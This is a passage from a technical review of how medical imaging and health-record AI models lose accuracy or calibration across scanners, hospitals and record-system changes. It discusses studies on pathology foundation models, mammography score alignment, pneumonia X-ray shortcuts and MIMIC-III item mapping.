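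*UWarp* (2025) tested whether an individual patient's score would change on another scanner, which accuracy figures do not show. It aligned scans of 50 slides from five scanners and compared the scores from a model that predicts whether breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy. Agreement varied between pairs of scanners, and scores from the 3DHISTECH scanner correlated least with the rest. The comparison sensibly used both the correlation and the average absolute difference in score, since the correlation stays at 1 when a scanner adds the same amount to every score.

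### Foundation models and large-scale pretraining

A foundation model is a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of images, most of them not labelled with a diagnosis. It converts each new image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers fit a much smaller model to the embeddings for each medical task. Tests in 2025 and 2026 show that scanner differences still affect foundation models, although many hoped that training on so many images would prevent this.

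Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, provide the best paired evidence. They scanned the same H&E slides, from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital, on five scanners from three manufacturers. They compared 13 pathology models and one network trained on everyday photographs. On top of each, they fitted small models for five tasks, such as grading the tumour or predicting its hormone-receptor status. They did this fitting on slides from a separate public collection and repeated it ten times with different splits of those slides.

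AUROC was broadly similar across the scanners, although most models graded tumours less well on one of them. The models' decisions were less consistent. Each model made five decisions per patient, one per scanner, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and the task. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Decisions can change while AUROC stays stable, as with the theory section's invented scanner, which changes the decision for 248 of 1,000 patients.

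For most pairs of scanners, one machine's images also gave systematically higher predicted probabilities than the other's for the same slides. Two of the five machines were the same Hamamatsu model, and their probabilities agreed almost perfectly, so repeat-scan noise is unlikely to explain the other differences. Thiringer and colleagues present the calibration results as curves without a summary error, so it is unclear how many patients would cross a given threshold.

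A high kappa can also be misleading, because a model that calls almost everyone negative will give consistent results on any scanner. Only 8.8% of the patients with a recorded result had HER2-positive tumours, and the network pretrained on everyday photographs gave fairly consistent HER2 predictions even though it separated positive from negative tumours poorly.

Larger and newer models were not reliably more robust. Two models trained on captioned images were the most consistent overall, but they were not among the most accurate on the medical tasks. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at Lunit, a medical AI company, had already found scanner bias in five foundation models, using 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners (*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, 2025).

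*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) examines the broader differences between medical centres. Its benchmark, PathoROB, uses data from 34 centres to examine which images a model places close together. It counts close pairs that show the same kind of tissue from different centres (SO) and close pairs that show different tissue from the same centre (OS). The robustness index is SO/(SO + OS), so a model that groups images by centre scores low. The journal version (2026) reports robustness deficits in all 20 models. Since the centres also differ in their laboratories and patients, PathoROB cannot isolate the scanner's effect.

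Some of the largest performance losses were in blood cell classification. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple white blood cell classifiers on embeddings from 15 models, using images from one source, and tested them on three other public datasets. The F1 score, averaged over five cell types, was between 0.98 and 0.997 on the original source and fell by 34–72% on the other datasets. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35. The model that ranked first on the original source ranked tenth on one of the other datasets.

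Those datasets differ in laboratory, preparation and patients as well as in scanner, so the scanner's share of the loss is unknown. The starting figures may also be too optimistic, because Sharma and Tapadiva had to split the data by image, and cells from one patient could appear in both training and testing. Rescaling the model's confidence with data from the original source reduced the calibration error only to 0.32, while rescaling with labelled data from the new source reduced it to 0.07. Calibration therefore needs checking on each machine or site, using diagnoses from that machine or site.

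Luu and Tuchinov tested brain-MRI models on an easier task, recognising which of four common types of scan an image was. They fitted a classifier to all but one of 17 public datasets, which held 4,167 scans in total, and tested it on the one left out. All eight sets of features they compared worked within a dataset, but most failed on a new one. Two brain-specific foundation models did no better than an untrained network, while two trained on many organs and several kinds of scan transferred well. Variety in the training images seems to have mattered more here than whether they showed the same organ.

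### Correcting the embeddings

How easily a scanner effect can be corrected depends on its form. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined one model's embeddings of PLISM images under a single stain. Each scanner's embeddings formed a cloud of similar shape in a different position, so subtracting each scanner's average would remove much of the shift. Subtracting averages did not help in the brain-MRI failure, because the direction in the embedding that separated one scan type from another changed from dataset to dataset. Study design may partly explain the difference, since only the scanner varies in the PLISM comparison, while the brain datasets also differ in diseases, patients and preprocessing.

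*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* trains a model to give similar embeddings for the same spot of tissue under two different combinations of scanner and stain, and different embeddings for other spots. The team fine-tuned seven pathology models this way, then tested how often each one matched a tile of tissue to the correct tile among 256 from another scanner or stain. The tests used combinations in which at least one scanner or stain was new. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct matches from 75–98%, depending on the model, to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains.

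These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the test tiles came from the same places in the tissue as the training tiles. The PathoROB index also improved for all seven models, but the team had used it to choose which version of each model to keep. Accuracy on most other medical tasks held steady or improved, but calibration worsened for several models.

Other repairs adjust embeddings that the model has already produced. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used other regions of a slide to estimate the scanner's effect on the region of interest, and reduced the average distance between paired embeddings by 16.3–38.5%. A smaller distance does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In the Stockholm study, the network trained on everyday photographs had the smallest distances between scanners because it placed all the slides close together, even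 dissimilar ones.

The same caution applies to brain scans. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, converted scans of the same people taken at several sites to a common appearance. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 0.79 to 0.42. In a separate test, an Alzheimer's classifier trained on Siemens scans had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.60 on raw GE scans and 0.65 with a related correction, a difference that was not statistically significant.

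### Four makes of mammography machine

Breast screening provides the clearest measurements of a moving operating point. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a cancer-detection model on images from four makes of machine. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron Medical Technologies, which sells AI for breast screening, but the model was a standard image-recognition network they trained for the study on 12,285 UK cases.

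They set the threshold on cases from scanner A, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and kept it for the other scanners. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a test that flags healthy and diseased cases equally often and 1 for a perfect test.

| Scanner | Make and country | Cases | Images with cancer | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
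|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hologic, UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | Reference | Reference |
| B | IMS Giotto, Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | Siemens, UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | GE Healthcare, UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

AUROC held up on all four machines. On scanner B, the model still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts, but its scores had shifted so far that the old threshold no longer separated the two groups well. Correcting the scores more than doubled Youden's index without changing the model.

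Youden's index hardly changed on C and D, although Roschewitz and colleagues report that the balance of sensitivity and specificity shifted on every new dataset and that the correction largely restored it. The index changes little with modest shifts because a gain in sensitivity offsets a loss of specificity. In the invented model with 84% for both, the index is 0.68. If a scanner adds 0.3 to every score, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 76% and the index falls only to 0.66. But the share of healthy women flagged rises from 16% to 24%, which a screening service would notice.

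Each scanner imaged different women, and only scanner B's cases came from Hungary, so the size of the effect on B may partly reflect differences in patients or practice. A second experiment, on public pathology images from two unseen hospitals with different staining, followed the same pattern as scanners C and D. The balance shifted and the correction restored it, while the index stayed close to 0.86.

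### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment step by step

Roschewitz and colleagues call their correction Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It needs no diagnoses from the new machine and has three steps.

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set from the known machine and on an alignment set from the new one. For each set, work out the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores below any value.
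2. Build a conversion that sends each percentile of the new scores to the same percentile of the reference scores, with straight lines between neighbouring points.
3. Put every later score from the new machine through the conversion, then apply the old threshold.

With F for a cumulative distribution,

aligned score = F_reference⁻¹(F_new(original score))

If 90% of scores on the new machine are below 0.62 and 90% of reference scores are below 0.35, the conversion changes a score of 0.62 on the new machine to 0.35. It keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot change AUROC on that machine. For the same reason, it cannot compensate for images that contain less information about the disease.

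Moving the threshold would give the same decisions as UPA, but UPA also adjusts the probabilities, which matters if clinicians read them or use them to set priorities. On scanner B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.14 after alignment, close to the 0.13 on the reference machine. Alignment thus reproduces the reference machine's calibration, including its errors.

Each machine has its own conversion, so a change in the device mix does not affect the correction. An alignment set of 250 cases, or 1,000 images, was enough to restore the balance on the mammography machines. At scanner B's rate, about 18 of those 1,000 images would show cancer, but the method does not need labels identifying them. Results were stable with about 1,000 reference cases.

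The group then simulated a software update by sharpening scanner A's images from one week onwards. With 250 cases a week, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly. UPA soon restored it by refitting the conversion each week to the previous two weeks' scores. But in the first week after an update, those scores come only from old images, so the conversion used for the first 250 or so women would not fit the new software. The experiment also did not test a manufacturer's actual update.

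### When prevalence changes as well

UPA makes the new scores follow the reference distribution, so the model always flags the same share of patients as it did on the reference set. This is correct only if the share of patients with the disease is also about the same. Roschewitz and colleagues state this assumption, and the invented scanner from the theory section gives a numerical example.

In the reference set, 10% of patients have the disease and the model flags 227 of every 1,000 patients. The model then moves to a referral clinic where 30% have the disease and the scanner adds 0.8 to every score. UPA still flags 227 of every 1,000, although 300 are now ill. It subtracts too much from the scores near the threshold, which has the same effect as using a threshold of 1.64 on the old scanner instead of the correct 1.

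| Per 1,000 patients at the clinic, 300 of them diseased | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Diseased patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96% | 58% | 584 | 11 |
| UPA with the original reference set | 64% | 95% | 227 | 108 |
| UPA with a reference set adjusted to 30% diseased | 84% | 84% | 363 | 48 |

The unadjusted correction misses more than twice as many diseased patients as the correct one. It would give the same 64% and 95% if the clinic had kept the old scanner and only the prevalence had changed. In that case the model would have needed no correction, and UPA would have caused the whole error.

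The last row of the table follows Roschewitz and colleagues' suggestion to resample the reference set until its prevalence matches the new site's. This requires knowing the new prevalence. Screening programmes usually know it roughly, and it tends to vary little between sites with similar populations. In the invented model, a fall in prevalence from 2.5% to 1.8%, like that between scanners A and B, would shift sensitivity and specificity by less than one percentage point each. The method suits routine screening much better than a ward during an outbreak.

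Sharma and Tapadiva tested a related correction on real images of blood cells, standardising embeddings with the average and spread of each new batch. It helped when the batch contained equal numbers of each cell type, but lowered the F1 score by 0.07 with a realistic mix, in which neutrophils dominate. A version that first predicted each cell's type and then weighted the types equally raised the average score in all 18 combinations of dataset and mix, by 0.059 overall, though it lowered the score for some individual models.

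### How to build a robustness test

A robustness test should base its alterations on how the machine forms an image. Hernández and colleagues plan to vary X-ray tube voltage and exposure in fixed steps, along with compressed breast thickness and compression force, and to keep both the raw and the processed images. Thiringer and colleagues list colour response, resolution, image compression and post-processing as the differences between makes of slide scanner.

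Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to MRI in *ROOD-MRI*, a public platform for testing models that outline structures in the brain. It alters scans to mimic artefacts and differences between sites in noise, contrast and resolution. Models were highly susceptible to these changes. Adding altered images to the training data helped substantially with normal anatomy such as the hippocampus, but the models still lacked robustness when outlining lesions, so good test results on an easy structure may not carry over to a harder one.

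Severity levels should run from everyday changes to slightly beyond the worst the hospital expects. A label such as "moderate" means little unless it is tied to a real machine. Service records and image headers can supply the usual range of settings. If some slides have been scanned on two machines, the measured difference between the scans can set the scale.

The hospital should write down a pass criterion for the operating point before running the test. For a screening model, it might require that, at every level within normal use, sensitivity at the existing threshold fall by no more than 3 percentage points and the share of healthy women flagged rise by no more than 2 percentage points. Scanner B would have passed a criterion based on AUROC alone. Counting the patients whose decision changes also helps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Young, Fernandez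 and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, did something close to this for skin cancer. They tested models that had matched dermatologists on conventional measures and found that simple transformations such as rotating the photograph led to false positive or false negative predictions for 6.5–22% of skin lesions, depending on the test dataset.

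Results should include the worst case as well as the average. Before correction, the average Youden's index over scanners B, C and D was 0.51, which does not represent any of the three and hides the failure of B. However, the worst result in a long series is partly due to chance. With 100 diseased patients in each test and a true sensitivity of 84%, the lowest of 40 independent results would typically be about 8 percentage points below the true value by chance alone. Using the same patients at every setting reduces this problem, and repeating the test at the worst setting on new cases shows whether the failure is real.

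The test should also cover preprocessing. Thiringer and colleagues normally discard blurred parts of a slide, but they switched this filter off for the paired comparison because, for some slides, the amount it removed varied considerably between scanners. A test that begins after the filtering step would not measure the filter's contribution to the error.

### Do synthetic changes predict real ones?

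The blood-cell study supports a common objection to robustness tests, that artificial alterations are a poor guide to real scanners. One family of models was unaffected by synthetic changes to the stain, so it would have passed a stain test, yet it did badly on images from a different laboratory's system. Of the factors that could be measured, a shift in the average value of each feature correlated best with the failure. The synthetic stains had not reproduced this shift.

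Evidence from brain MRI suggests the opposite. Luu and Tuchinov cite a study by Mielcarz and colleagues that tested five foundation models on seven simulated artefacts and found 3DINO the most stable and BrainIAC the most sensitive. On real datasets, 3DINO was one of the two models that transferred well, and BrainIAC was one of the two that did no better than an untrained network. BrainIAC was also among the models that were sensitive to the scanner when the same 20 people were imaged on eight scanners.

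Neither result settles whether controlled tests predict performance on real datasets. The blood-cell datasets differed in much more than stain, so a test of stain alone had little chance of predicting the outcome. In brain MRI, the agreement was in the ranking of a few models, and the task on real datasets was to recognise the type of scan, which is much easier than detecting disease. A hospital also cannot tell from a correct ranking how much sensitivity it will lose.

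If a model fails a synthetic test under a mild change that its machines could plausibly produce, the evidence supports holding it back until someone has investigated. A pass covers only the changes tested. A pathology department that is replacing a scanner can get better evidence at little expense by scanning some of its slides on both machines before removing the old one.

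## Comparisons across hospitals and across software changes

### Pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems

External validation measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two hospitals. Researchers fit a model to one hospital's data, then test it on new cases from that hospital (an internal test) and on cases from another hospital (an external test).

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with neural networks that detect pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

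| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did significantly worse on the other hospital's X-rays than on X-rays from their own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the comparison could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

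Comparing different networks on the same hospital's images (down a column) is fairer than comparing one network's scores across hospitals (along a row), because one hospital's cases may be harder than another's. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, but it was only 0.033 behind the network trained at NIH, which scored just 0.750 on the same images. The NIH network scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but it was 0.107 behind the Mount Sinai network there.

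The network trained on both sites had an AUROC of 0.733 on NIH X-rays and 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays, but 0.931 on the two sets combined. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

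A network can do this because X-rays contain clues to where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but covering it would have done little to hide the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

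This is what researchers usually mean by a "shortcut", a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but has no fixed connection with it. The same shortcut was available inside Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one manufacturer's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

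To test whether the difference in prevalence was enough to cause the problem, the group built training sets with 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the sites. With 5% at each site, AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana. The experiment shows that unequal prevalence inflates the internal result, but it is weaker evidence that the shortcut harms patients elsewhere, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana results overlap widely.

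It also changes how to read the main finding of Zech and colleagues, that performance fell significantly in three of five external comparisons. One of those falls, from 0.931 to 0.815 when the network trained on both sites was tested in Indiana, comes mostly from the inflated starting figure. The 0.815 was the best result of any network in Indiana, and slightly better than the same network's result within either of its training hospitals.

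### Hip fractures and the machine that took the picture

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) examined what a network relies on. From 23,557 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai, networks identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the scanner brand with 0.98, and whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with 0.79. They predicted fractures with an AUROC of only 0.78. Hospital-process variables alone, such as the scanner, the department and the priority flag, predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89.

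The group then tested the fracture model on sets in which healthy X-rays increasingly resembled the fracture cases in everything except the fracture.

| How the researchers chose the healthy X-rays | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other process variables | 0.52 |

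The last figure is no better than chance, which suggests that the model would lose most of its accuracy at a hospital with different machines and practices. The study didn't measure that drop directly, because all the X-rays came from a single health system. The result also shows that matching on age and sex alone, often the only patient details in public image collections, would not have revealed the problem.

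The model was weak, and its design probably encouraged the shortcut. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and kept only ten summary values. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. This process was unlikely to preserve a fine fracture line, as Badgeley and colleagues more or less acknowledge. They chose the simplification because they had many models to compare.

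They repeated the matching test on a stronger model from Adelaide, Australia, and its AUROC was 0.99 with or without matching. That model first located the hip joint and then processed it at much higher resolution. Its patients all came from emergency departments, where fractures were less strongly associated with the machine used, and fewer variables were available for matching. The Adelaide model may well be free of the shortcut, but its test was also easier to pass.

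A shortcut of this kind can improve predictions. If a hospital's emergency department scanner handles most of the fractures, knowing which scanner took an image helps predict a fracture at that hospital. But the shortcut can mislead when the link between scanner and fractures changes, or when a doctor counts the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that the patient has just fallen may raise the estimate again because of a high score that already reflects the fall. Double counting reduces performance much less than a changed link does. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that handled them together.

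### Public X-ray collections in 2025

Seven years later, the gap remained despite much larger collections and better networks. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain. The networks assigned six labels, including pneumonia, enlarged heart and "no finding". The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven networks, averaged over the six labels.

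| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Some pairs transferred well. Every network trained on PadChest scored above 0.80 on ChestX-ray14, and one network trained on CheXpert did better in Spain (0.88) than at Stanford (0.82). Other pairs performed close to chance. Rafferty and Rajan kept the thresholds they had chosen on the training collection, as a hospital installing a finished product would. With those thresholds, sensitivity was very high and specificity very low in most external tests, so the networks flagged many healthy people.

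These results probably overstate how badly a carefully built model would do. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR barely beat chance on CheXpert, although both collections come from American hospitals and were labelled by the same software, so they should not be the worst-matched pair. Similar networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest scored anywhere from 0.49 to 0.86. All the runs used one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is luck. PadChest also had only 48 images with a collapsed lung after preparation, which leaves about five for testing, and that label makes up a sixth of the average.

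The labels are another source of doubt, because the software that extracts them from radiologists' written reports makes mistakes. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with many of them. If each collection has its own pattern of mistakes, a network that has learned one pattern loses points on another collection even for X-rays it reads correctly.

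A good average at the second hospital can also hide poor results for some patients. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS news article, describes work that Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues presented in December 2025. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to another. The models that were best on average in the first setting could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the cases in the second. With chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or disease of the lung's lining. The method searches for groups in which the ranking of models reverses, so it will find bad cases where they exist, and the 6–75% range is not the share of patients whom a typical model fails.

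### One hospital, two record systems

The clearest evidence on records comes from the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced the CareVue record system with MetaVision in 2008. The units' records make up MIMIC-III, a public dataset on which researchers have tested many models. Each system had its own item numbers, so heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision.

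The public version of MIMIC-III does not show the real year of treatment, because its curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years under a special agreement. They used the first 24 hours of data from each of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. For each year from 2003 on, they retrained four kinds of model on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

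The models received the same measurements in raw and grouped forms. The raw form had 181 laboratory results and vital signs, each under its own item number. For the grouped form, experts sorted these into 68 clinical categories, converted each category to one unit and averaged the values. Heart rate, for example, became one category, whichever system had recorded it. The largest fall in the table is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year.

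| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network that models gaps) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

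The raw models failed because the change moved heart rate from item 211 to a new item, 220045. Item 211 was then blank for every patient, so the model applied its learned heart-rate weight to a default value, and it had not been trained on item 220045. The inputs also included a missingness indicator for each item and the time since staff had last measured it. After 2008 these inputs showed that none of the old measurements had been taken, a pattern that no patient in the training data could have had. Grouping put the new heart rates back into the column that the model had been trained to use.

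This comparison identifies the cause more clearly than most comparisons between hospitals, because the raw and grouped versions share the same patients, hospital and outcome. The item numbers and their grouping therefore account for the difference. Grouping also raised the average for every model and reduced the share of missing values from over 90% to 78%, so it was not quite a neutral repair.

Most of the raw models did not recover quickly, even when retrained each year on all data up to the previous year, including growing amounts from the new system. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years. A hospital that responded to the 2008 drop by retraining once a year would have run a poor model for a long time, whereas a correct mapping of item numbers would have prevented most of the loss from the first day. This supports the 2021 checklist's advice to check mappings before retraining.

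Automatic methods did less well than the experts. One approach matched each item's written description to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary. This partly preserved the performance of the logistic regression and GRU-D, but not that of the random forest or the LSTM. Compressing the inputs with a general statistical method worked less well than using the raw items.

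Splitting MIMIC-III at random, the usual way of testing, would have hidden this failure because both record systems would appear in both the training and the test data. The random forest on raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 with a random split, but 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it year by year. With grouped items, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

### From one hospital's records to another's

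Models built on records face the same difficulty when they move between hospitals, because each hospital has its own item numbers. Nestor and colleagues describe a study by Gong and colleagues (2017) that treated CareVue and MetaVision as stand-ins for two institutions and found that matching items by their descriptions improved transfer. They also mention Johnson and colleagues (2018), who used eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from many hospitals, to build models meant to work at new hospitals. Johnson and colleagues assumed that the hospitals share most of their inputs, so good transfer within such a collection does not show that a model would work at a hospital whose records are structured differently.

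Language models that read an item's name instead of its number may not fully avoid the problem, even though "heart rate" means the same thing in both systems. Matching items by description has had mixed results. A correctly named value can also come from a different test, or reflect a different choice about whom to test.

Hospitals differ a great deal in what they measure. Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *From prediction to practice*, built models to predict harmful rises in creatinine or bilirubin, blood markers of kidney and liver damage, in chemotherapy patients at three UK hospitals. The researchers kept only patients with complete blood tests for the first six cycles of treatment. That left 627 of 999 patients (63%) at the first hospital, only 144 of 530 (27%) at the second and 1,280 of 1,840 (70%) at the third. The hospitals also differed in how fully staff recorded other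 illnesses, such as diabetes, and in patients' creatinine levels before treatment. Nobody had previously noticed the difference in creatinine.

Watson and colleagues still report that their models generalise. On data not used for training, the F2 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but gives sensitivity more weight, was 0.78 for bilirubin and 0.69 for creatinine. For types of cancer absent from the training data, it was 0.74 and 0.68. These results are encouraging, particularly for new cancers, but the researchers had removed the patients with gaps before testing, which also removed the most obvious difference between the hospitals. At the second hospital, the finding covers about a quarter of the patients, probably those staff followed most closely, whereas in use the models would have to handle all of them.

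### When the same entry means different things

Some differences between sites are easy to see once someone looks. British laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre and American ones usually in milligrams per decilitre, so a normal result is about 80 in Britain and 0.9 in the United States. A model built for the American unit will treat a normal British result of 80 as a sign of kidney failure. Laboratory codes can also differ in detail. MetaVision had separate item numbers for glucose from a finger prick, from serum and from whole blood, while another hospital might use one code for all three.

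A less obvious problem is that a blank field can mean different things at different hospitals. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used data from two German hospitals, which contained no medication records until 2016 at one and 2018 at the other. For a patient seen in 2017, an empty medication list at the first hospital may mean that the patient took no drugs, while at the second it means only that the data did not yet include medication. A model fitted to pooled data from both hospitals would learn a mixture of the two meanings.

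Test-ordering habits can also predict patient outcomes. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues, which found that process variables, such as when a doctor ordered a test, predicted death better than the test results did. That signal depends on local policy, as with the lactate orders in the theory section.

Diagnostic codes are perhaps the hardest case, because they often serve as both inputs and the definition of the outcome. In the German data, for example, the heart and diabetes centre recorded delirium in 1.15% of cases over the whole period, but in around 3% in 2019–2021. The rise coincided with a campaign at the hospital to recognise and treat delirium better. The researchers discarded the early years because a model fitted to them would have learned from many delirious patients whose records listed no delirium.

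*Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital research group's summary of two of its own papers, examines dementia codes in American hospital claims from more than 3,000 counties between 2016 and 2018. The most common code was F03.90, for unspecified dementia, and in every state more than 75% of hospital stays with dementia had a non-specific code. Patients often received a specific code for Alzheimer's disease first and the vague one at later stays, although nothing about their disease had become less certain. Coding differed more from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia. Local characteristics together explained 38% of the variation between counties.

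The group gives the example of two patients with the same diagnosis code. One received it at a large teaching hospital after brain scans and memory tests, and the other during a hurried emergency visit in the countryside. The chance that a specialist would confirm the diagnosis differs between them. In the terms of the theory section, P(Y given X) differs between the two sites even though the format of X is identical.

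The proposed remedy is the Signal Fidelity Index (SFI), which scores the reliability of each patient's record. It is the average of six components, including how specific the codes are, how stable they are from one visit to the next and whether the patient takes a drug that fits the diagnosis. The index then adjusts the model's prediction:

adjusted prediction = original prediction × [1 + α × (SFI − reference SFI) / reference SFI]

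The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and developers choose it once for each disease using confirmed diagnoses. For dementia it was 2.5. If a patient's index is 20% below the reference, the bracket is 1 − 2.5 × 0.2, or 0.5, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 15%.

In tests on 3,550 synthetic datasets, the adjustment raised the F1 score for dementia by 34.9%. MGH says that validation on real patients is still necessary. The formula also lowers the prediction when a record is vague and inconsistent, which is questionable because such a record makes the prediction less certain rather than lower. Someone with dementia who has only seen a doctor in an emergency department would get a lower score because of poor care, and such patients are more common in the counties where coding is furthest from the norm. Part of the gain may also come from the index adding evidence about the disease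 as well as the record, since a patient who takes a dementia drug and sees a specialist is more likely to have dementia.

### What a common data model can fix

A common data model is a shared structure into which different hospitals convert their records. The widely used OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) model defines a standard set of tables and a standard number for each clinical concept. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging records between systems. Like OMOP, it mostly addresses the schema, specifying, for instance, that a laboratory result should arrive with a code, a value and a unit in fixed places.

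| Difference between sites | Example | Does a common data model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name or number of an item | Heart rate as item 211 or 220045 | Yes, if someone has mapped both correctly |
| Unit | Creatinine of 80 or 0.9 | Yes, if the unit is recorded and software converts it |
| Method of measurement | Glucose from a finger prick or from serum | Only partly: the codes can keep them apart, but someone must decide whether the model should |
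| Who gets tested | Complete blood tests for 27% or 70% of chemotherapy patients | No |
| Meaning of a diagnosis | Dementia code from a specialist or from an emergency visit | No |

Grouping the three methods in the glucose row made the Boston models more robust, because the category continues to receive data when staff switch methods. But the earlier example of high-sensitivity troponin shows the risk of merging tests that give different readings for the same patient. Standard codes make it possible to keep tests separate, but they don't determine whether grouping or separating them is better for a given model.

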